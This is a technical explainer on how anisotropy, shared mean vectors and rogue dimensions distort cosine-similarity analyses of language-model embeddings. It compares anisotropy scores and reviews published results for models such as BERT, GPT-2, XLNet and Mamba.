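# How anisotropy and rogue dimensions distort measures of representation geometry

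## Embedding vectors, cosine similarity and two ways they mislead

The representation geometry of a language model is how the vectors it computes when processing text are arranged in space. Researchers measure angles and distances between these vectors to draw conclusions about meaning, grammar, and how much two languages have in common inside one model. These measurements can mislead because, in many models, almost all vectors point roughly the same way, or a few of the numbers in each vector are so much larger than the rest that they determine the result by themselves. *Anisotropy* is the general name for this unequal use of directions. A *rogue dimension* is a single coordinate whose mean or variance is so large that it dominates the calculation.

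A high similarity score between two words may therefore reflect how the words are related, or it may only reflect an average vector that every word shares, or three coordinates out of several hundred. Any geometric result needs to be checked for both effects before it is treated as a finding about the model.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a starting vector, a list of *d* numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector of the same length for every token, using information from other tokens in the text. A coordinate is one position in the list, such as the 308th, and is the same position for every token. Many papers call it a dimension or a neuron. The original English version of BERT, a much-studied model that learns by filling in masked words,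 has 12 layers and 768 coordinates (Jurafsky and Martin, *Masked Language Models*, a chapter in the January 2026 draft of their textbook).

A *contextual embedding* is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer. It belongs to one occurrence of a word in one sentence, whereas older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produced static embeddings, with one vector for each vocabulary entry. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives the example of "dog" in a sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. A static method uses the same vector for both. If a model's vectors for the two occurrences differ, the difference comes from the surrounding text.

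### The arithmetic

The dot product of two vectors u and v multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d. The norm ‖u‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of u · u. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference, ‖u − v‖. Both measures are computed from sums over coordinates, and one coordinate can contribute nearly all of a sum.

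The remaining terms describe a collection of vectors. The mean vector μ holds the average of each coordinate. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. The leading principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most around their mean, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A principal component can coincide with one coordinate, but it usually combines many. Researchers often plot high-dimensional vectors on the top two components. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) does this with 1000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capital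 cities.

*Centering* subtracts the mean vector from every vector. The mean comes from a *reference sample*, a set of vectors that stands for the whole space.

### What researchers infer from the geometry

The most common inference is that vectors with a high cosine represent similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a plot that gives this some support, in which BERT embeddings for "die" form separate clusters for the English verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article. Researchers also compare *offsets*, the differences between two vectors that are meant to differ in one attribute. If the offset from "vine" to "grape" is parallel to the offset from "tree" to "apple", an example from the lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), researchers conclude that the model encodes the relation "grows on" as a direction. Comparisons of whole collections of vectors lead to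 claims about shared spaces, for instance that a multilingual model represents sentences in different languages in a common form.

All of these inferences depend on the assumption that angles and distances reflect the vectors as a whole. Two small examples show different ways this assumption can fail.

### A large shared mean

Take four vectors with three coordinates each:

a = (10, 1, 0), b = (10, 0, 1), c = (10, −1, 0), d = (10, 0, −1)

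The cosine of a with b is 100/101, or 0.990, and the cosine of a with c is 99/101, or 0.980. All four vectors look like near-duplicates by this measure because they share a large mean, (10, 0, 0). Subtracting that mean turns a into (0, 1, 0), b into (0, 0, 1) and c into (0, −1, 0). The cosine of a with b is then 0, so they are perpendicular, and the cosine of a with c is −1, so they point in opposite directions.

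This is the *narrow cone*, in which all vectors share a large common mean, so any two have a cosine near 1. Each vector is the mean μ plus a remainder. Averaged over many random pairs, the remainders cancel out of the dot product, leaving ‖μ‖². If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine is therefore about ‖μ‖² divided by the average squared length, which is 100/101 in the example. A mean half as long as a typical vector raises the average cosine only to about 0.25, and reaching 0.99 requires a mean nearly as long as the vectors themselves.

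*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a type of language model that condenses the text so far into a running state. Ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics, stock markets and pizza, gave final state vectors with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.9999. The vectors for a sentence about a cat on a mat and one about quantum entanglement both began −0.0024, 0.0045, and their third values differed only in the fourth decimal place. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453 for the same ten sentences, so the result depends on the choice of vector as well as the model.

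When embedding vectors lie in a cone, a cosine similarity can't be interpreted without knowing the average for unrelated pairs. Ethayarajh describes a hypothetical word whose occurrences in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If the average for random words is 0, the word hardly changes with context. If it is 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than two random words typically are, which implies that the word changes a lot with context.

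A shared mean changes the scale of similarity scores but does not always change their order. In the four-vector example, a is closer to b than to c both before and after centering, although the shared mean shrinks the gap between the two scores from 1 to 0.01. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found something similar in static vectors that lie in a cone. Subtracting the mean moved the rank correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and human ratings from 0.283 to 0.271 on one set of word pairs and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

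However, a large mean can also change the order of the similarities. Adding e = (10, 3, 0) and its mirror image (10, −3, 0) leaves the mean unchanged. After centering, a and e point in the same direction and have cosine 1. Before centering, their cosine is 0.982, lower than the 0.990 between a and b, which share only the mean. When the mean μ dominates and the remainders r and s are small and perpendicular to it, the cosine is approximately 1 − ‖r − s‖² / (2‖μ‖²). This depends on the distance between the remainders, so a long remainder can lower the score even when its direction matches.

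Euclidean distance does not have this problem, because the mean cancels in u − v. The vectors a and b are 1.41 apart both before and after centering. The mean cancels in offsets for the same reason.

### A coordinate with high variance

Now take three vectors whose large coordinate changes sign:

p = (20, 1, 0), q = (20, 0, 1), r = (−20, 1, 0)

| Pair | Cosine | Cosine without the large coordinate | Euclidean distance |
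|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.998 | 0 | 1.41 |
| p and r | −0.995 | 1 | 40 |

The vectors p and q have nothing in common apart from the large coordinate, yet their cosine is close to 1. The cosine of p and r is close to −1, although their other two coordinates are identical. In this example, both the level and the order of the cosine scores are wrong, and Euclidean distance also gets the order wrong. Squaring makes the problem worse for distance, since a difference of 40 adds 1,600 to the sum. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites a similar 2001 argument by Aggarwal and colleagues that squaring lets a few large coordinates dominate Euclidean distance, so summing absolute differences is often more meaningful in high dimensions.

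Centering does not help in this case. Suppose the three vectors belong to a sample of eight, made up of every vector of the form (±20, ±1, 0) or (±20, 0, ±1). The mean vector is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The variances are 400 for the large coordinate and 0.5 for each of the others, so the leading principal component lies along the large coordinate and carries 99.8% of the variance. Random pairs have strongly positive cosines about as often as strongly negative ones, so the average is zero. Someone who checked only the average cosine would see no cone and might conclude that the space was not distorted.

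*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) distinguishes two ways a coordinate can affect cosine similarity. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant pushes the average cosine towards 1, while the differences between pairs still come from the rest of the vector. If a coordinate instead has a mean near zero and a very large variance, it produces those differences without changing the average. Timkey and van Schijndel care more about the differences, which seems right for comparisons within a single space, because they determine which words count as close to each other. For comparisons between layers or models, the inflated average is enough to mislead.

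Real rogue dimensions often combine both faults. Timkey and van Schijndel describe theirs as lying far from the origin and having disproportionately high variance. But vectors can form a cone without a rogue dimension. Rotating the four vectors of the earlier example can change their mean from (10, 0, 0) to (5.77, 5.77, 5.77) without changing any cosine, and then no coordinate stands out. The static vectors that Mimno and Thompson examined are an example, with most of their 50 coordinates falling mainly on one side of zero.

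### How the distortions came to light

Both distortions were found in static vectors before contextual models became the main object of study. In 2017 Mimno and Thompson sampled 400 words from vectors trained with skip-gram, one of the word2vec methods, and found that every one had a positive dot product with the mean. The effect grew with the number of randomly drawn "negative" words used in training, and GloVe vectors trained on the same text did not show it. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, did find a sizeable mean in a published set of GloVe vectors, about 38% of the average norm, but many individual vectors can still point away from a mean of that size. Across the sets they examined, the mean's norm was between a sixth and a half of the average. After they removed the mean, much of the vectors' remaining length was in roughly 8 directions out of 300. Ethayarajh then measured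 random pairs of words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an earlier contextual model) and found a cone in almost every layer. In GPT-2 the average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last. Timkey and van Schijndel later split the cosine into its coordinates and traced most of it to between one and five of them, rather than to the whole space. In the last layer of XLNet, a model from the same period, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08.

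The vectors of newer models still lie in a narrow cone. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested 21 models from five families and found average random-pair cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where the models' languages overlapped most. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) treats raw cosine as unreliable for models of program code for the same reason. The figures from Holmström and colleagues also show that a shared mean and unequal variance don't always occur together. OPT-6.7B, a mainly English model from 2022, and Qwen3-8B, a multilingual one from 2025, both have an average cosine of 0.99, but accounting for 98% of the variance takes 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B.

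## Measuring how anisotropic a layer is

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine but very different numbers of principal components because the two scores depend on different properties. The average cosine depends on the vectors' shared mean, while the number of components depends on how the variance around that mean is spread across directions. Researchers use both scores, along with several others, to measure anisotropy, so "this layer is highly anisotropic" can mean that the layer has a cone, a dominant direction or both, depending on the score used.

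### Scores that respond to the shared mean

The most common score is the mean cosine of random pairs. Ethayarajh estimated it for each layer from 1,000 randomly sampled words, and Holmström and colleagues used 5,000 random pairs of token vectors. A short derivation shows what it measures. Divide each of the N vectors in a sample by its own length to get a unit vector û. The cosine of two vectors is the dot product of their unit vectors, so the average over all N² pairs, with each vector also paired with itself, is

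(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ûᵢ · ûⱼ = ((1/N) Σᵢ ûᵢ) · ((1/N) Σⱼ ûⱼ) = ‖m‖²

where m is the mean unit vector. Leaving out the self-pairs changes this to (N‖m‖² − 1)/(N − 1), which is almost the same number once N is in the thousands. The mean cosine is therefore the squared length of a single vector, and two layers with the same m get the same score however much their variances differ.

The mean cosine can miss a dominant coordinate. Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates that follow independent normal distributions with mean zero, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the other 767 with a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for 10,000 of the total variance of 10,767, or 93%. The mean cosine is still 0, the value for a perfectly even space, because the mean unit vector is zero.

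Averaging the cosines between random pairs can hide anisotropy because positive and negative values cancel. Squaring the cosines before averaging prevents this. The root-mean-square cosine in this layer is about 0.72, compared with the 0.036 expected if all 768 variances were equal. Computing it requires only the cosines already used for the mean.

The mean-norm ratio, which *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports next to the mean cosine, works with the raw vectors instead of unit vectors:

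mean-norm ratio = ‖μ‖ / (average of ‖x‖)

If all vectors have the same length, the mean-norm ratio is the square root of the mean cosine. For StarEncoder, a code model, the ratio runs from 0.97 to 0.99 across layers. Squaring those values gives 0.94 and 0.98, which matches the range of its mean cosine, so the two scores carry nearly the same information for this model. The scores differ greatly when a few vectors are very long. Suppose one vector in every hundred has length 1,000 and always points the same way, while the rest have length 1 and random directions. The mean-norm ratio is then 0.91 and the mean cosine is 0.0001.

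The length of the mean vector is hard to interpret unless it is divided by the typical length of the vectors. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the vectors that six language models store for their vocabulary entries. The mean vector of GPT-OSS-120B had length 21.99, against 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B, and Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic. But its mean cosine was lower, at 0.05 against 0.13. If the GPT-OSS-120B vectors are similar in length, that length is about 98, so the mean vector is long mostly because the vectors themselves are long.

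### A score that mixes the mean and the variance

Mu and Viswanath used a score based on the partition function Z(c) = Σ exp(c · x), where c is a unit vector and the sum runs over the sample. The score is the smallest value of Z(c) over all directions c, divided by the largest, so it equals 1 when Z(c) is the same in every direction. For short vectors, Z(c)/N is approximately 1 + c · μ plus half the average of (c · x)². A low score can therefore come from the mean, the variance, or both. The score also depends on the scale of the vectors because of the exponential. When the vectors are long, the one with the largest c · x contributes most of Z(c), and the score can fall towards 0 even for a sample drawn from a spherically symmetric distribution.

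Researchers cannot search every direction, so they try only the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where X has one vector per row. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object in *IsoScore* that this shortcut makes the score depend on the orientation of the data. In their test, the score for a two-dimensional cloud was 0.445, then 0.673 and 0.669 after they rotated the cloud by 120 and 240 degrees. The objection is probably mistaken, because eigenvectors rotate with the data, so rotation should not change the score. For a normal distribution with the covariance they give, the score should be about 0.449 in every orientation. Using the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of the columns gives 0.670 for both rotated clouds, which suggests an error in the test code. The score does depend on scale and on the mean, though, which is reason enough to prefer separate scores.

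### Scores that respond to the spectrum

The spectrum is the list of variances along the principal components, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. The participation ratio turns it into an effective number of directions:

participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

The participation ratio equals k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. In the 768-coordinate example it is 10,767² / (10,000² + 767), or about 1.16.

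Holmström and colleagues instead count the fewest components whose variances add up to at least 98% of the total. This is also a reasonable definition of *effective dimensionality*, but it can give a very different value. In the 768-coordinate example, the large coordinate accounts for 93% of the variance, and reaching 98% takes another 552 small ones, so the count is 553. With a 90% threshold, the count is 1. The two measures can differ this much because the participation ratio depends mostly on the largest variances, while the 98% count depends heavily on the many small ones.

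Real models show the same sensitivity to the threshold. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, it takes 20 components to explain 98% of the variance but only 2 to explain 90%. The true count at 90% could be 1, because the procedure never keeps fewer than two components. Ten of the 21 base models that Holmström and colleagues tested have a count of 2 at the 98% threshold, and the true count for any of them could also be 1.

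Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore to replace the older scores. It also starts from the spectrum. The numbers below are for the eight-vector sample from earlier, in which one coordinate is ±20 and the average cosine is zero.

1. Rotate the vectors onto their principal components, keep all n of them, and list the variances. Here the list is (400, 0.5, 0.5).
2. Rescale the list so that its length as a vector is √n. This gives (1.732, 0.002, 0.002).
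3. Take its distance from (1, 1, 1), the list for equal variances, and divide by √(2(n − √n)), the largest distance possible. The result is the isotropy defect δ, here 0.998.
4. Convert the defect into a number of directions in use, k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n. Here k is 1.005.
5. Rescale so that the score runs from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(n − 1). Here it is 0.0025.

The formula for k simplifies to the participation ratio. After step 2 the list has squared length n, so its squared distance from the list of ones is 2n − 2S, where S is the sum of the rescaled variances. Substituting this into step 4 gives k = S²/n, which is the participation ratio. For two-dimensional samples with variance 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other, Rudman and colleagues report k = 1.9996, 1.6105 and 1.0281, close to the 2, 1.6 and 1.027 that the participation ratio formula gives.

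IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled by the width of the layer. This helps when comparing layers of different widths, but it gives strongly anisotropic layers scores that are all close to zero. In a layer of 768 coordinates, participation ratios of 1.16 and 10 become IsoScores of 0.0002 and 0.012.

All of these spectrum scores need centered vectors. For the four vectors in the earlier cone example, the participation ratio is 2 after centering but 1.02 when computed from the average squares of the raw coordinates, because the shared mean then counts as a direction of very large variance. Ethayarajh's companion measure, the share of variance that the leading component explains among random words, has this problem as written. Its formula uses the singular values of the uncentered vectors, so in a cone it mostly measures the mean again.

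The following table compares the scores on three constructed layers of 768 normally distributed coordinates. The values are for an unlimited sample.

| Layer | Mean cosine | Mean-norm ratio | Partition score | Participation ratio | IsoScore | Components for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean zero, all variances 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 768 | 1 | 753 |
| Mean zero, one standard deviation of 100 | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 1.16 | 0.0002 | 553 |
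| Mean of length 277, all variances 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | about 0 | 768 | 1 | 753 |

None of the scores shows whether a dominant direction lies along one coordinate or combines hundreds of them. Finding out requires decomposing the cosine into each coordinate's contribution.

### Whether the mean cosine measures isotropy at all

Rudman and colleagues argue that the mean cosine does not measure isotropy. They call a distribution isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, which means equal variance in every direction and no correlations. From this definition they derive six requirements for a score. It should ignore the mean, which plays no part in the definition, as well as the overall scale and any rotation. It should also fall to 0 as one variance grows, rise linearly with the number of directions in use, and reflect the whole sample when part of it has an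 extreme shape. In their tests, IsoScore met all six requirements and the mean cosine met only the one about rotation.

One of the recorded failures is hard to believe, since multiplying zero-mean vectors by a constant leaves every cosine unchanged. The important failure is that the mean cosine depends on the mean of the vectors. Subtracting that mean typically brings the mean cosine close to 0 but leaves the covariance unchanged. A researcher who relies on the mean cosine will conclude that centering made the space isotropic, even in the 768-coordinate layer where one coordinate has 93% of the variance. Rudman and colleagues criticize a 2021 paper by Biś and colleagues for this reason. That paper reported that centering improved the isotropy of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but it used the partition score, which also depends on the mean.

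An anisotropic space therefore need not be a narrow cone. Points spread along a line through the origin are as anisotropic as possible under the covariance definition, yet half of them can point in the opposite direction from the other half. Vectors can also form a narrow cone without being anisotropic under this definition, as in the third layer in the table, which has an IsoScore of 1.

Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. With 768 coordinates, that corresponds to a participation ratio below about 139. The scores did not decline significantly from early to late layers, whereas Ethayarajh's mean cosines generally rose with depth. Both findings can be correct, because the mean vector can grow while the shape of the covariance spectrum stays the same.

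Rudman and colleagues got lower mean cosines than earlier studies. They attribute this to sampling noise, because they used 250,000 pairs where others used as few as 1,000. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the mean over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Any large gap seems more likely to come from differences in the text or in how each study sampled its words.

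There is still a good case for keeping the mean cosine. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "isotropic". Ethayarajh uses it for vectors spread uniformly over directions from the origin, which excludes a round cloud far from the origin. The mean cosine is also the baseline needed to judge whether any single cosine is high, and IsoScore cannot supply it.

Ethayarajh subtracts this baseline from each similarity. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, also divide the result by 1 − μ, giving (s − μ)/(1 − μ), where s is the raw cosine and μ is the mean cosine for unrelated questions. Unrelated questions then average 0 and identical vectors score 1 in every model. But the division can greatly magnify small differences. A raw difference of 0.01 becomes 0.48 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose baseline is 0.979, and 0.05 for Aya-Expanse-8B,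 whose baseline is 0.794. Because of this, Park and colleagues plot raw values when they compare layers. Neither adjustment changes the order of the similarities within a layer.

The mean cosine is also a poor guide to how much useful information the similarities retain. *Lost in State Space* compared cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity. Averaged token vectors from RoBERTa, a model about the same size as Mamba-130M, had a mean cosine of 0.984 and a rank correlation of 0.650 with the ratings. Averaged Mamba outputs had a higher mean cosine, 0.997, and a lower correlation, 0.236. But reading Mamba's output at the last token of each 32-token stretch raised both the mean cosine, to 0.9999, and the correlation, to 0.316.

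### Values in recent models

Computing these scores requires access to a model's internal vectors, so the figures below cover only open models. The figures all come from studies published in 2026, which did not all average the same thing.

| Models | What each vector represents | Mean cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 models from five families | One token, in text from ten languages | 0.86 to 0.99, at one layer per model | Holmström and colleagues |
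| Ten models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | A question, averaged over its tokens | 0.79 to 0.98 | Park and colleagues |
| StarEncoder | A program, averaged over its tokens | 0.94 to 0.98 across layers | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* |
| CodeLlama-7B | A program, averaged over its tokens | 0.74 to 0.97 across layers | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | A program, averaged over its tokens | 0.84 to 0.95 across layers | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* |
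| Mamba-130M | A sentence, as the model's final state | 0.9999 | *Lost in State Space* |
| Six models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base and GPT-OSS-120B | A vocabulary entry, before any context | 0.01 to 0.45 | Shravan |

Averaging over tokens alone raises the mean cosine, because the shared mean is unchanged while the tokens' deviations from it partly cancel. If single tokens have a mean cosine of 0.5 and their deviations are independent, averages over 20 tokens have a mean cosine of about 0.95. Tokens from one sentence are not independent, so the real increase is smaller, but sentence and token values still aren't directly comparable.

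Vocabulary vectors are much less concentrated than the vectors inside the network. The mean cosine is 0.02 for the vocabulary vectors of Qwen3-32B but reaches 0.99 for token vectors in the middle of smaller Qwen3 models. This agrees with Ethayarajh's earlier finding that the input layer was usually the least anisotropic.

The mean cosine also varies by layer, which a single figure for a whole model would hide. In four of the five families that Holmström and colleagues tested, it rises quickly after the input, stays high through most of the network and drops sharply in the last two layers, unlike in GPT-2. In XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, it also dips to 0.57 partway through, which doesn't happen in the other XGLM models.

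The choice of text can matter even more, if the Mamba results are right. Mamba's averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453 on the ten unrelated sentences described earlier, but 0.997 on 1,500 pairs from a standard similarity benchmark. Many of the benchmark's pairs are close in meaning, which should raise the average somewhat, but not to 0.997, because the benchmark also contains unrelated pairs and nearly all of them would need cosines close to 1. *Lost in State Space* doesn't explain the discrepancy. The 0.453 comes from only 45 distinct pairs and deserves little weight. The mean cosine for the final state changes less between the two sets of text, and is 0.9992 on the benchmark.

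### A minimal diagnostic

Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting at least the mean cosine of random pairs and the effective dimensionality alongside any geometric result. This is a sensible minimum for every layer the analysis uses, since it covers both the mean and the spectrum. If the concern is a few dominant directions, the participation ratio of the centered vectors is the better measure of effective dimensionality. The number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance can be in the hundreds even when one coordinate has nearly all of it.

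A high mean cosine with a large participation ratio suggests that the vectors lie in a cone but are otherwise spread evenly. A mean cosine near 0 with a participation ratio near 1 suggests a dominant direction without a cone. When the mean cosine is high and the participation ratio is near 1, both problems are present. None of these combinations shows that the model works badly. In the study by Holmström and colleagues, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the most extreme values and also the best transfer from English to other languages.

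A few thousand random pairs are enough to estimate the mean cosine, but estimating the spectrum takes far more vectors than the layer has coordinates. For normally distributed vectors with n equal variances, a sample of N vectors gives a participation ratio of roughly n/(1 + n/N). Such a layer with 4,096 coordinates would appear to have about 800 effective directions with 1,000 vectors, and about 3,900 with 100,000. Holmström and colleagues used 100,000 vectors, with 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages.

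The description of the sample should include the source and language of the text, the number of vectors, and whether each vector stands for a token, an averaged text or a vocabulary entry. It should also include whether common words appear as often as they do in the text, and whether the sample contains the opening token and any special markers, because these can have unusually long vectors, and a handful of such vectors can dominate the mean and variance.

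## Finding the dimensions that dominate the cosine

A high mean cosine or a low participation ratio shows that a layer is distorted, but not which coordinates cause the distortion. To find them, Timkey and van Schijndel split the mean cosine into one term per coordinate, then delete the coordinates with the largest terms and check whether the same pairs of tokens still come out as similar.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

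Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The first half of the procedure uses this sum directly.

1. Draw random pairs of token vectors from one layer.
2. For each pair, compute the term uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) for every coordinate i.
3. Average each coordinate's term over all pairs. These averages add up to the mean cosine.
4. Divide each average by the mean cosine to get the coordinate's share.

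If all 768 coordinates of a layer contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%.

The derivation that turned the mean cosine into ‖m‖² also works for one coordinate at a time. The term for coordinate i, averaged over all pairs, is mᵢ², where mᵢ is the i-th entry of the mean unit vector m. The shares therefore describe the direction of m and contain no information about variance. In any cone, the direction of m accounts for the whole mean cosine, and the shares show whether that direction lies mostly along a few coordinate axes. Timkey and van Schijndel's evidence supports the claim that the cone's axis lies almost entirely along a few coordinate axes, which is narrower than their conclusion that anisotropy is not a global property of the space.

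### Deleting the top coordinates

A coordinate can supply nearly all of the mean cosine without affecting which pairs score higher than others, so the procedure continues.

5. Delete the k coordinates with the largest shares from every vector.
6. Recompute the cosine of each pair, including the lengths.
7. Compute the Pearson correlation r between the old and new cosines, and square it.

The r² is near 1 when the remaining coordinates determined the differences between pairs and near 0 when the deleted ones did.

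The small examples from earlier show why we need to check both a coordinate's contribution to the mean cosine and the r² between the cosines before and after deleting it. In the cone of four vectors, such as (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the first coordinate supplies the entire mean cosine, but deleting it gives an r² of 1 because every old cosine equals (100 + new cosine)/101. In the sample of eight vectors with ±20 in the first coordinate, that coordinate's term averages roughly zero, yet deleting it gives an r² of only 0.07 over the 28 pairs.

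The eight-vector sample also shows that step 5 can overlook a coordinate with a mean of zero, however large its variance, because the step ranks coordinates by share. Ranking the coordinates by variance as well identifies those with high variance that step 5 misses.

r² can also be low when the deleted coordinate is constant. Adding (10, 3, 0) and (10, −3, 0) to the four-vector cone lowers r² to 0.25, although the first coordinate is still 10 in every vector. The two new vectors are longer than the others once that coordinate is deleted, and this changes the order of the cosines.

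### Results for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet

Timkey and van Schijndel applied the procedure to four models with 768 coordinates and 12 layers each. They took 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles, in 128-token inputs, and sampled 500,000 pairs. The table gives their results for some of the later layers.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
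|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate had a share above about 10%, and r² stayed at 0.93 or higher even after five deletions.

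Deleting only one coordinate (k = 1) can miss the problem, as it does in layer 11 of GPT-2. Three coordinates in that layer contribute almost equally to the cosine, so after one is deleted the other two still dominate it, and r² barely changes.

A larger share also doesn't always mean a lower r². The top coordinate's share is 76% in GPT-2's layer 12 and 67% in BERT's layer 8, but deleting it changes the cosines much less in GPT-2 (r² of 0.82) than in BERT (0.40).

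In layer 12 of XLNet, the dominant coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others stay near zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the dominant coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, the mean cosine would be about 0.986. The measured value is 0.884, so the coordinate must be much smaller or even negative for some tokens, which is consistent with the very low r².

In these results, the values for deleting three and five coordinates are identical to three decimals in every layer of all four models, although they differ for word2vec and GloVe. One set is probably a copy of the other, so the 0.352 for GPT-2 may be the value for five deletions.

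Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, this time ranking coordinates by variance. In GPT-2's layer 9, r² was 0.990 after deleting one coordinate and 0.002 after deleting three. In BERT's last layer, r² was also 0.990 after deleting one coordinate, compared with 0.213 in the cosine test. This suggests that the dominant coordinate in that layer reorders the cosines through its large mean, since deleting a coordinate with a large variance would have reordered the distances too. The Euclidean rows for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine rows, so they are probably another copying error. The claim that XLNet's distances depend on a single coordinate is based on those rows.

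Deleting a few coordinates also changes a conclusion about what the models represent. With the full vectors, two occurrences of the same word in the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had no higher cosine similarity than two random tokens, which suggested that those layers no longer encoded word identity. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random tokens in every layer of every model, and the mean cosine of random pairs never exceeded 0.25.

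### Which tokens have the large values

The dominant coordinates often respond to a token's position or to punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the highest-variance coordinate of each layer for 10,000 Wikipedia tokens, and in many layers the values formed two groups, one of which contained only the first token of each input (position 0) or only the full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in position 0 had a mean cosine above 0.99, whatever the words were, while tokens in other positions had a mean cosine of 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

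Tokens in position 0 can dominate the variance even though they make up only one in 128 tokens. Suppose position 0 always has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, all other tokens have 0 there, and the remaining 767 coordinates each have a variance of 10. The large coordinate then has a variance of about 69,800 and accounts for 90% of the total. Yet 98% of random pairs contain no token from position 0, so the coordinate has no effect on their cosines. A spectrum score would make this layer look dominated by one direction, even though nearly all comparisons in it are sound.

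Averaging over tokens can carry the problem into the sentence average. If the average includes position 0, the value of 3,000 contributes 300 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 150 in a sentence of 20, so the coordinate now varies with sentence length.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much the choice of tokens matters in real models by recomputing the leading principal component's share of the variance without the first token of each input. The inputs are up to 128 tokens long.

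| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no opening marker | 8.79% | 8.69% |

In GPT-2, almost all of the dominance came from at most about 1.3% of the tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of it remained after earlier tokens were excluded, so later tokens must also have extreme values.

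The figure for Gemma-2-2B may be low only because these runs of Llama and Gemma left out the beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS), a special token that tokenizers usually put before the text. Massive activations are extremely large values in a fixed coordinate on a few particular tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found them in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input included BOS, so Gemma-2-2B could look as lopsided as GPT-2 if the marker were included.

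Some dominant directions have no obvious trigger. In the model that *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) examines, the directions with the most variance barely correlate with position or token frequency (both correlations are below 0.08 in absolute value). The paper takes this as a sign of coordinates with huge, nearly constant values on every token. Such a coordinate varies little relative to its mean, but its variance can still exceed that of ordinary coordinates. However, a weak correlation doesn't rule out a first-token effect. If these are rank correlations, a coordinate that is extreme only at the first of 128 positions would have a correlation with position of only about −0.02.

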